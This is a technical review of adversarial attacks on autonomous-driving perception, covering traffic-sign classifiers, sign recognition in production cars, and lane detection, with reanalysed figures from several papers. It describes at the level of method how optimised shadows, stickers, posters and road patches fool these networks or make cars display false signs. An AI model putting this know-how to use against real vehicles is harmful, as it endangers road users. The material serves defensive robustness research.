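In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested all three attacks on networks that the attacker had not used. The paper proposes a training method called LAMDA, but also reports scores for the same networks with ordinary training and no defence. The networks include two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which build up an image's content from small local patterns, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16.

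The team optimised the adversarial images against two source models, gtsrb-cnn for the German signs and lisa-cnn for a 16-class version of LISA. The names match the classifiers of Eykholt and colleagues, whose designs Zhong and colleagues reused. The team then tested every network on the same images, so the scores measure how well the attacks transfer. None of the networks had been trained on adversarial images.

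| Dataset | Network | Clean (%) | Light (%) | Shadow (%) | RP2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| | ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 55.3 |
| | Swin-T | 99.5 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 58.9 |
| LISA | ResNet-18 | 99.3 | 48.4 | 61.6 | 51.5 |
| | ResNet-34 | 98.6 | 42.3 | 58.4 | 56.8 |
| | Swin-T | 98.7 | 40.8 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
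| | ViT-B/16 | 98.9 | 43.3 | 60.2 | 43.6 |

On GTSRB, RP2 caused the largest drop in all four networks and light the smallest. On LISA, light caused the largest drop in all four and shadow the smallest. Averaged over the networks, the drop under light was 23.5 points on GTSRB and 55.2 on LISA. The average drops for the other two attacks differed much less between datasets, at 33.3 points on GTSRB and 38.7 on LISA for shadow, and 39.8 and 47.7 for RP2.

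The four networks show the same pattern within each dataset, so the choice of network can't explain the reversal. But the signs, the number of classes and the source model all differ between the datasets. American signs may be easier to disguise with light, or the light images for LISA may have been stronger. The success rates on gtsrb-cnn and lisa-cnn would help decide between these explanations, but the LAMDA paper doesn't report them.

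The ranking of the networks also changed with the attack and dataset. Swin-T was the most accurate under shadow and RP2 on GTSRB, but the least accurate of the four under light on LISA. ViT-B/16 scored lowest under RP2 on LISA, 13 points below ResNet-34. Neither transformers nor convolutional networks did better overall, and a higher clean score didn't predict a higher score under attack. The paper reports only accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the errors were spread across all signs or concentrated in a few classes, which macro F1 would have helped to show.

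The shadows probably lowered accuracy less here because they were made for a different network. The attack of Zhong and colleagues cut their own GTSRB network's accuracy to 9.5% at the standard darkness, while the four networks here kept 57% to 71%. If the shadows were about equally strong in both tests, most of them did not cause errors when transferred to another network.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé also attached a printed RP2 pattern, two horizontal paper bars covering about 19% of the surface, to a real Speed Limit 35 sign and photographed it from 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 metres. The four undefended networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. That is somewhat lower than the RP2 scores in the table, but all 16 classifications come from four photographs of one sign, and the paper gives no result for the same sign without the bars.

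### Two vision transformers under shadow

ViT-B/16 kept an accuracy of 68.1% on shadowed GTSRB signs, while ViT-small kept 23.1% in the three-task study. Their scores differed by less than 3 points on clean images. Both are vision transformers trained on clean GTSRB images, both papers cite the shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues, and the two teams overlap.

ViT-small's result is an outlier. YOLOv5-cls, the other sign classifier in the three-task study, scored 55.8% under shadow, close to ResNet-34's 56.7% in the table above.

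The unnamed source model is one possible reason. If it was ViT-small, YOLOv5-cls faced only a transferred attack, which would fit the two scores.

The strength of the attack could account for much of the gap too. Zhong and colleagues repeated their experiment with darker and fainter shadows:

| Lightness factor $k$ | Success on LISA-CNN (%) | Success on GTSRB-CNN (%) | Average queries per success, GTSRB-CNN |
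|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (darkest) | 100.00 | 97.37 | 98 |
| 0.43 (average real shadow) | 98.23 | 90.47 | 127 |
| 0.70 (faintest) | 72.71 | 66.73 | 343 |

Changing only the shadow's darkness changed the attack's success rate on GTSRB-CNN by 31 points. Faint shadows also took more than three times as many queries as dark ones, so an attacker who stopped early would miss many successful attacks. The LAMDA paper reports neither the darkness of its shadows nor the length of its search. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé searched for shadows that still fooled the classifier after random changes to the image, whereas the three-task study describes adjusting the shadow through a differentiable renderer.

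Training choices can have an equally large effect. For comparison with its own method, the LAMDA paper tests ViT-B/16 trained with several common techniques meant to help a network generalise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered its accuracy on shadowed GTSRB signs from 68.1% to 48.0%. Adding blur and noise to the training images lowered it to 44.8%. On LISA, label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, lowered accuracy under shadow from 60.2% to 22.3%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. (The paper's table lists the drop to 22.3% under shadow, but its text attributes it to the light attack.) An ordinary change in training can therefore bring even ViT-B/16 down to about the level of ViT-small. The paper doesn't say whether its networks were pretrained on a larger image collection, which is common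 for transformers and could matter just as much.

ViT-B/16 is also the larger of the two models, but the evidence that size helps is weak. The larger ResNet did worse than the smaller one under shadow on both datasets, by 4.7 points on GTSRB and 3.2 on LISA.

The two sets of test images may also differ in ways the papers don't describe. The LAMDA paper doesn't report how many adversarial images it used or whether they include ones that failed to fool the source model. Discarding those failures would make a set harder. Testing ViT-small and ViT-B/16 on the same shadowed images would separate the effect of the images from that of the networks.

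RP2 scores vary just as widely. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023), in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*, tested a public classifier that scored 97.6% on GTSRB. On stop signs with RP2 patterns, it scored 0% for two pattern styles and 6.6% for a third. The undefended networks in the LAMDA paper scored 50% to 67% on GTSRB under an attack also called RP2. Chaghazardi and colleagues tested only stop signs and don't report how many, so the zeros may come from only a few images. Under AdvCam, an attack that disguises its pattern as stains, the public classifier scored 66.6%.

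### Faint noise over the whole image

Shadows and stickers are easy to see, but a person may not notice a pixel-noise attack, which changes every pixel by at most a small limit $\epsilon$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates once, for each pixel, whether a lighter or darker value would increase the network's error, then shifts the pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculating the direction after each one, and keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

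Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) compared the two methods in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. They mainly studied a system in which three networks vote on each sign, but they also tested each network alone. PGD took ten steps from a random starting point. The noise limits were 0.03 and 0.05, which would be about 8 and 13 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. ArTS is another traffic-sign dataset.

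| Dataset | Network | Clean (%) | FGSM 0.03, drop | FGSM 0.05, drop | PGD 0.03, drop | PGD 0.05, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | AlexNet | 94.28 | 1.33 | 2.13 | 47.38 | 52.66 |
| | VGG16 | 97.34 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 40.57 | 46.05 |
| | EfficientNetB0 | 98.16 | 0.84 | 1.39 | 42.69 | 47.04 |
| ArTS | AlexNet | 98.55 | 1.16 | 3.10 | 16.44 | 20.69 |
| | VGG16 | 99.56 | 1.01 | 2.17 | 9.32 | 10.16 |
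| | EfficientNetB0 | 99.39 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 7.25 | 7.18 |

On GTSRB, PGD lowered accuracy by at least 24 times as many percentage points as FGSM with the same noise limit. Raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.05 added only 4 to 6 percentage points to the PGD drops. A noise limit therefore indicates little about the loss of accuracy unless the paper also reports how the attacker chose the noise.

Gao and colleagues don't say which model they used to generate the noise. EfficientNetB0 scored 0.07 points higher on ArTS with the larger PGD limit than with the smaller one, which suggests that they may not have optimised the noise against each network separately. A larger limit should normally make an attack more effective when it is optimised against the network being tested, although a difference this small could also be chance.

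The study also shows that accuracy does not measure how dangerous a network's errors are. Gao and colleagues graded each possible confusion between two signs by its likely consequences. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 belongs to the most severe grade, while mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing counts as harmless. In the GTSRB test of 6,315 images, AlexNet made 539 errors of the most severe grade under PGD at 0.03, VGG16 made 195 and EfficientNetB0 made 118. EfficientNetB0 lost 2 points more accuracy than VGG16 but made about 40% fewer of these errors.

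The PGD drops on GTSRB (41 to 53 points) look similar to the RP2 drops in the LAMDA paper (33 to 46 points), but the attacks were restricted in very different ways. A shadow of average darkness lowers a lightness of 0.80 to about 0.34, a change roughly nine times the larger PGD noise limit, but it affects only part of the sign. PGD noise is tiny but covers the whole image, including the background, which someone at the roadside can't control. Eykholt and colleagues also note that a camera may not register such small changes. The PGD results therefore apply mainly to an attacker who can edit the image after the camera has taken it.

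### A patch around the edge

Most stickers cover part of the number or symbol, so a driver may notice them. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined their patch to a thin ring along the sign's border. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and it covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. A generator network, trained with full access to the target classifier, fills the ring with a pattern that misleads the classifier but stays close to the sign's colours and texture.

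The team trained four classifiers on TSRD, a dataset with 58 kinds of sign. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 96.8% to 99.4%. The team then selected 265 images from 53 classes that all four classifiers had identified correctly. Accuracy on this set was therefore 100% before the attack, so the attack's success rate equals the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Best digital success, attacked directly (%) | Success of printed images made for GTSRB-CNN (%) |
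|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.1 | 78.3 |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.0 | 43.3 |
| ResNet18 | 89.2 | 46.7 |
| ResNet50 | 80.1 | 51.7 |

The digital figures are each attack's highest success rate during 100 rounds of training, so they slightly overstate how well the attacks work. In the early rounds, success rates were as low as 31% to 52%. The figures for MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 come from the paper's table, because its text swaps them.

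Ji and colleagues also compared their patch with PGD and the shadow attack on ResNet18, giving each the same number of attempts. The three did about equally well. The large differences between attacks in the LAMDA paper may therefore be partly due to how well each attack transfers, not just how harmful it is when aimed directly at the network.

In the digital transfer test, the team showed the other networks images that had already fooled the source model. Up to 74.0% of these images fooled the other networks too. An attacker starting with a new sign should expect a lower rate, because the attack might not fool even the source model. Images made for GTSRB-CNN transferred best, while images made for the ResNets or MobileNetV3 rarely fooled GTSRB-CNN. If the same is true of shadows and light, the LAMDA paper's use of gtsrb-cnn as a source model may have produced lower classifier scores than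 a ResNet source would have.

Ji and colleagues then printed the GTSRB-CNN images on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four networks classified every unaltered print correctly in the same positions, so distance and angle alone didn't cause the errors. The printed patch succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the source model, about 6 points below the best digital result, and in 43% to 52% on the other three networks.

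The differences among those three networks are probably too small to interpret. All four printed success rates are consistent with a test of 60 photographs, or a small multiple of 60. The margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 13 percentage points with 60 photographs and about 7 with 180. Ji and colleagues report taking 18 photographs for each category of sign, so the printed test may have covered only some of the categories.

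Success on the source model stayed about the same from one angle to another but fell as the camera moved back. The team suggests that this is partly because the prints were small, so fewer pixels of the pattern reached the camera from further away. A sign three times as wide as an A4 sheet (21 centimetres) would look the same size from 4.5 metres as the print does from 1.5 metres, which is still very close for a moving car. The team also cropped the photographs to the sign, by hand or with software, before classification, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Even so, *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) reports success rates of at least 60% for a reflective patch against the complete systems in two production cars from 2024.

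## Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

Unlike the sign classifiers in the previous section, the traffic-sign recognition system in a production car has to find signs in a stream of camera frames, classify them and decide what to show the driver. Attacks that work on research networks often fail against these systems. When researchers drove four recent cars past signs altered so that the cars wouldn't detect them, the sign was missing from the display in only 6 of 90 drives. A 2025 attack that makes cars report nonexistent signs succeeded in 97% of drives with two other cars.

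*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a car's perception system under real driving conditions. The paper describes this as the first such demonstration on a commercial system. A result from one system doesn't show how many other cars the same method would fool.

### Four cars and three published attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They withhold the exact models but say the four are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognised stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, and car 2 recognised both.

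The team tried three hiding attacks, which alter a printed sign so that the system fails to report it: a version of the RP2 sticker attack, SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing", 2019) and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes", 2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers with advice from the original authors. The rebuilt versions did not exactly match the published success rates.

The team had no access to the networks inside the cars, so they optimised each attack against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. The detectors were YOLOv5, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The team made three drives for each of 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign type. They drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons,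 starting about 50 metres from the sign.

The cars don't show frame-by-frame detections, so the team judged the attacks by what the display showed. A speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, and the attack succeeded if the limit did not appear at that point. A stop sign had to appear on the display before the car passed it.

The table gives the number of successful attacks out of three drives.

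| Attack | Source model | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 control drives, so recall fell from 100% to 93.3% on the adversarial signs. The original papers reported transfer success rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. FTE had also fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed in all 30 drives here.

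Two of the six altered stop signs defeated car 2 every time. This is a serious weakness that the average does not show, because an attacker needs only one sign that works. The model an attack was optimised against mattered as much as the attack itself. RP2 worked only when optimised against Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when optimised against YOLOv5.

Three drives per combination is a small sample. Wang and colleagues say they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because all three results were the same. Exact binomial intervals can still be calculated, but they are wide. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate of 29% to 100%, and three failures with a rate of 0% to 71%.

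The team also estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of the five possible brands, even the brand they didn't test and the models they didn't drive. Models from one brand can use different cameras and software, so the true share could be much smaller.

### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs after detecting them, and tested this without any attack. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been.

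Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even when it had been visible for one second and a minute had passed. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot where the sign had been, while a stop sign stayed on the display until the car reached that spot. Car 1 did not keep the sign in memory. The team calls the design in cars 2, 3 and 4 spatial memorisation, because the car discards the sign when it reaches a certain place, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections between frames, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

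Memorisation makes a sign harder to hide and a false one easier to create. Suppose that a sign is visible for four seconds and that one second of detection is enough to store it. If an attack beats the detector in each second with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is

$$0.8^4=0.41.$$

A much weaker attack can make a false sign appear. If it fools the detector in each second with a probability of only 20%, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

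$$1-(1-0.2)^4=0.59.$$

The attack with a 20% success rate per second therefore works more often than the one with 80%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that frames are independent. If the hiding attack instead worked throughout 80% of approaches and failed throughout the rest, perhaps because of the light, its success rate would stay at 80%, and the false sign would appear in only 20% of approaches. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, since neighbouring frames share the same print, lighting and camera angle.

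Memorisation also can't explain all of the cars' results. Car 1 had no lasting memory of stop signs, yet all six altered stop signs failed to fool it. Car 2 memorised stop signs and was the only car on which any attack succeeded. Many of the attacks may have failed because they transferred poorly to the cars' unknown networks. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because an attack on car 1 seems to count as failed if the car displayed the stop sign even briefly before passing it.

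### Scoring the whole approach

Most earlier studies averaged the share of frames in which an attack worked. Wang and colleagues propose two scores that estimate its effect over the whole approach to a sign, one for hiding (SysHA) and one for appearing (SysAA):

$$SysHA=\prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad SysAA=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance over which the system can detect the sign. It is divided into $n$ equal ranges, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in range $i$ in which the attack works. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs at least time $t$ to memorise a sign. It covers $vt$ in that time, so the exponent is the number of chances to memorise the sign within one range. The formulas generalise the four-second example.

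When the frame-level rates are equal, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA, because SysHA requires an attack to work in every stretch, while SysAA requires it to work in at least one. With a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%.

To apply the scores, the team printed attacked stop signs and filmed them outdoors at distances of 0 to 30 metres. In the direct tests, they ran each attack against its original target (YOLOv2 for RP2, YOLOv3 for SIB and YOLOv5 for FTE). The transfer columns show the average across six other detectors. All figures are success rates in percent.

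| Attack | Direct, per frame | Direct, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB, hiding | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE, hiding | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |
| SIB, appearing | 29.1 | 87.6 | 31.7 | 64.2 |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak at a single range of distances. RP2 fooled its own target in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the detector had time to find the sign. FTE was weakest between 15 and 20 metres, where it succeeded in 3.1% of frames.

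The new scores reverse the order of SIB's two attacks. Per frame, SIB seems much better at hiding a sign than at creating one, but over the whole approach, creating a false sign succeeds about twice as often as hiding a real one in the direct test and five times as often in transfer. The new scores don't change the order of the three hiding attacks in either setting. In transfer, RP2 ranks first and FTE last, the opposite of the order in the original papers, but this reversal already appears in the per-frame rates and comes from testing all three attacks on the same detectors.

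The measured benefit of a technical improvement can also depend on which score is used. SIB introduced a nested pattern, with separate regions for long and short distances. Adding it to an RP2 appearing attack raised the average share of fooled frames from 67.6% to 82.8%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already fooled the detector at some point during almost every approach.

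These percentages depend on the memorising time $t$, which the car tests showed only to be one second or less. For RP2's direct test at 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if $t$ is one second and 2% if it is half a second. Wang and colleagues therefore average over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

They also point out that the average transfer score for hiding, 12.6%, is close to the 6.67% success rate in the cars, and take this as evidence that memorisation is a major cause. But the two figures apply to very different speeds. A 50-metre approach lasts about 22 seconds at 5 mph and about 4 seconds at 30 mph. An attack that works in 90% of one-second stretches would hide the sign for all 22 seconds about 10% of the time, and for all 4 seconds 66% of the time. If the formula is right, the slow drives made hiding unusually difficult, and the same altered signs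 might succeed more often at road speed.

### False signs in two more cars

Appearing attacks have since worked well on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make a picture that a detector recognizes as a traffic sign. The picture is meant to look like graffiti or an advertisement, so an attacker could put it on a billboard or a T-shirt without touching a real sign.

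The attacker starts with a written description of a sign and replaces a feature that people rely on, such as the word "STOP", with something else, such as a painted ghost. The generator produces an image, and the software pastes it into a street scene and runs YOLOv5 on the result. It then adjusts the generator's inputs to reduce

$$L=L_s+\lambda L_d.$$

$L_d$ is large when the detector's confidence in the chosen sign is below its reporting threshold. $L_s$ is large when the picture does not match the altered description, as measured by CLIP, a network that compares images with text. Without $L_s$, the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between $L_d$ and $L_s$.

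Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them from 0 to 30 metres. YOLOv5 detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall, although the rate for the stop-sign poster fell to 47.8% at night. In daylight, the stop-sign poster also fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames.

The team tested two unnamed production cars from leading brands. One couldn't recognise stop signs, so they tried to make the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign instead. On a sunny afternoon, they placed the poster either directly ahead of the car or to the side, and drove past it ten times in each scenario while a person in the back seat watched the displays. After each drive, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear.

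The false sign appeared in 97% of drives. Ma and colleagues don't report the total number of drives, the speed or the distance at which the cars detected the poster. The result was probably 29 out of 30 drives if there were three scenarios, or 39 out of 40 if there were four. They also don't report a control poster, such as a similar but unoptimised picture, so some of the success may come from the cars recognising almost any round red-and-white shape as a sign.

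DiffSign's results differ from those of the hiding attacks in the direction expected from memorisation, but other factors could explain the difference. DiffSign used different cars and signs, and it transferred between research detectors far better than the older attacks did. The reflective patch from the previous section also worked against production cars, so the explanation may be that newer methods transfer better.

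Some people also read the posters as signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

### What the display leaves out

A dashboard shows whether the system reported a sign but not how confident the detector was, so outsiders can't tell a car that recognised an altered sign easily from one that barely did. They usually don't know which network or software version the car runs, and an update could change the result without their knowing. A displayed speed limit may not come from the camera, because some systems may also use map data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

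The tests also don't give accuracies for production cars that can be compared with the classification accuracies in the previous section, because Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a car would misread one sign as another, which most of the classifier experiments measured. The tests can't establish precision either, because both research teams chose how many false and real signs the cars passed.

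Neither test measured how a car would respond to a wrong sign reading. Ma and colleagues tested this only in the CARLA simulator, where the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs and never for posters from older appearing attacks. The older posters fooled the detector only at short range, too late to affect the car's driving.

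## Lane detection under misleading road surfaces and printed patches

A lane detector's output goes straight to the steering, whereas a misread sign may change only a number on the dashboard. Lane networks cope fairly well with road surfaces that happen to be misleading. In the largest test, shadows, glare, cracks and traffic lowered the accuracy of seven networks by about 5 points on average. Road patches that researchers optimised against four networks and inserted digitally into real images lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points. Neither figure measures whether the car would leave its lane, because the same number of misplaced lane points can affect steering badly or hardly at all.

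### How benchmarks score lane lines

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, set out the scoring rules of TuSimple, the highway benchmark. The evaluator samples each true lane line at a fixed set of image rows, $H$. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true point in the same row. For one line,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}tp_i,$$

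where $tp_i$ is 1 if the point in row $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator pairs each predicted line with the true line that gives it the highest accuracy.

F1 counts whole lines instead of points. A predicted line is a true positive if more than 85% of its points are correct. Any other predicted line is a false positive, and a true line without a good enough match is a false negative.

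In this example, an image has four lane lines and 50 sampled rows, which makes 200 points. The table shows the results when the network gets three lines exactly right and makes one mistake, and when it gets all four right but adds a fifth.

| Output | Correct points | Accuracy (%) | TP | FP | FN | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four lines right | 200 | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One line missing | 150 | 75 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 85.7 |
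| One extra line invented | 200 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 88.9 |
| One line bent, with 10 points wrong | 190 | 95 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75 |

The invented line lowers F1 by 11 points but leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy covers only points on true lines. The bent line is correct in 80% of its rows, just below the threshold, so it counts as both a false alarm and a missed line, and F1 falls five times as much as accuracy. But a completely missing line lowers accuracy more than F1. So when an attack lowers F1 much more than accuracy, the network is probably bending or inventing lines, not just missing them.

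CULane-style F1 matches lines by overlap. The evaluator draws each line as a band 30 pixels wide and computes the intersection over union of the predicted and true bands. For two vertical lines $d$ pixels apart,

$$IoU=\frac{30-d}{30+d}.$$

An error of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.5, and 18 pixels gives 0.25. So a line that is 18 pixels off along its whole length gets a perfect TuSimple accuracy score but fails an overlap test with the usual threshold of 0.5. F1 scores computed under the two rules aren't interchangeable, although Sato and Chen call the overlap measure almost equivalent to accuracy.

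### Fourteen kinds of misleading road

LanEvil++, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built in the CARLA simulator, tests lane networks on scenes that could mislead them by accident. It has 14 kinds of "environmental illusion" in four categories, each at five levels of severity. Some look very much like lane lines, such as the bright stripes that sunlight casts on the road through the gaps in a roadside railing.

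Zhang and colleagues trained seven networks on 40,000 clean images from the simulator, so no kind of illusion appeared in the training data. Of the 50,292 test images, 36,041 contain an illusion and 14,251 are unaltered originals for comparison. Both scores use TuSimple's thresholds of 20 pixels and 85%. The drops below are averages over the seven networks, in percentage points.

| Category | Kinds | Originals | Altered images | Accuracy drop | F1 drop |
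|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 5,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | From streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 2,051 | 6,441 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 4,600 | 17,000 | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Across all categories, accuracy fell by 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49. Shadow, which Zhang and colleagues name as the most disruptive category, lowered accuracy the most, but reflection lowered F1 slightly more. F1 fell more than accuracy in every category, as one would expect if illusions mostly bend lines or add false ones.

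| Network | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, altered (%) | Drop | F1, original (%) | F1, altered (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | 89.98 | 84.69 | 5.29 | 86.11 | 75.68 | 10.43 |
| CLRNet | 88.21 | 83.49 | 4.72 | 83.40 | 73.89 | 9.51 |
| GANet | 88.08 | 80.55 | 7.53 | 83.25 | 68.64 | 14.61 |
| LaneATT | 78.85 | 73.53 | 5.32 | 53.80 | 42.95 | 10.85 |
| BezierLaneNet | 75.52 | 70.00 | 5.52 | 47.95 | 39.49 | 8.46 |
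| UFLD | 69.90 | 65.45 | 4.44 | 31.65 | 23.57 | 8.08 |
| SCNN | 69.36 | 65.31 | 4.05 | 49.19 | 37.71 | 11.49 |

GANet lost the most on both scores. The paper's text describes it as the strongest network on clean images, but LaneFormer and CLRNet score higher in the paper's table. The description seems to be left over from an earlier version of the benchmark, which tested only five networks and did not include those two.

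The averages for the two added networks, LaneFormer and CLRNet, are plain means of the four categories, while those for the other five networks give more weight to categories with more images. If all seven averages were plain means, GANet's clean accuracy would be 89.08%, second to LaneFormer's, and its drop would still be the largest, at 6.96 points. Even on altered images, GANet was more accurate than four of the other networks were on clean images, so the network with the largest drop isn't necessarily the worst choice for a car.

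The severity of the illusion affects accuracy and F1 far more than the choice of network does. The mildest illusions lowered accuracy by 2.51 points and F1 by 6.94, while the most severe lowered them by 19.07 and 33.89. The reported overall accuracy drop is 5.27 points. It would be at least 5.8 if each level had the same number of images and the drops grew with severity, which suggests that the test set contains relatively few of the hardest images.

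### Why each altered scene needs its own original

Lane detection is harder on some roads than others, even without an added illusion. GANet's accuracy was 93.02% on the original scenes for the shadow category and 84.75% on those for the traffic obstruction category.

Comparing altered images with the wrong originals can reverse the result. Shadows lowered LaneATT's score by 6.59 points, from 86.07% on the originals of the shadowed scenes to 79.48% on the shadowed images. Using the average over all the originals, 78.85%, as the baseline would make shadows seem to have raised the score slightly.

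A change of dataset can produce an even larger false effect. Zhang and colleagues tested a LaneATT network trained on TuSimple, and its F1 fell from 96.77% on TuSimple to 48.34% on the LanEvil++ test set. Most of that drop probably comes from moving a network trained on real highways into a simulator with different roads and cameras, since the illusions lowered the score of a LaneATT network trained in the simulator by only about 11 points.

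Closely matched frames with and without illusions are harder to get on real roads. For *LanEvil*, the earlier version of the benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) drove the same highways and city streets repeatedly in different weather and at different times of day. They picked 1,400 frames with illusions and compared them with corresponding normal frames. A LaneATT network trained on TuSimple lost 7.48 points of accuracy to road damage, 8.61 to obstruction, 12.84 to reflection and 13.55 to shadow.

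The four categories rank in the same order as in the simulator, but the drops are about two to three times as large. The illusions may be harder in reality, or the team may have picked striking examples. Some of the drop may also come from differences in traffic and light between passes along a street at different hours.

### What accidental illusions say about attacks

LanEvil++ does not optimise its illusions against any network, so their average effect estimates how much performance a lane network loses by chance. An attacker who could choose among these scenes would pick the most damaging ones, causing a larger loss than the average even without optimisation.

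Combining illusions doesn't seem to help an attacker much. In a small trial with 100 images per pair, Zhang and colleagues combined illusions from two categories, and GANet's accuracy fell by 8.3 to 9.4 points. Shadow and reflection together lowered it by 9.2 points, but each alone had lowered it by at least that much in the main test. The two tests used different scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker gains more from finding the right pattern than from combining several.

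### The dirty road patch

Before anyone used optimised patches, researchers at Tencent made Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane by placing white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. *Dirty Road Can Attack* presents an attack designed for roads with proper markings. It uses a grey patch like those that road crews use to cover cracks, printed with a pattern that resembles dirt.

The real lane lines stay visible and in place because the team redraws any that the patch covers. The pattern can only brighten the patch's grey background and must stay dimmer than the lane lines. In the main tests, it can change at most half of the patch's pixels. To a driver, the patch therefore looks like a stained road repair between correct lane markings.

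The attack targeted OpenPilot, which people can install in more than 80 car models. Its lane-centring system detects the lane lines in each camera frame, plans a path between them and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, fooling the network in only one frame would move a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, so the patch has to work in many consecutive frames.

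This makes the optimisation harder than it is for a sign. Once the patch has pushed the car slightly to the left, the camera sees the road from further left, so each new view depends on how the patch has already changed the car's path. Optimising the patch therefore required a way to predict those later views without driving the road thousands of times.

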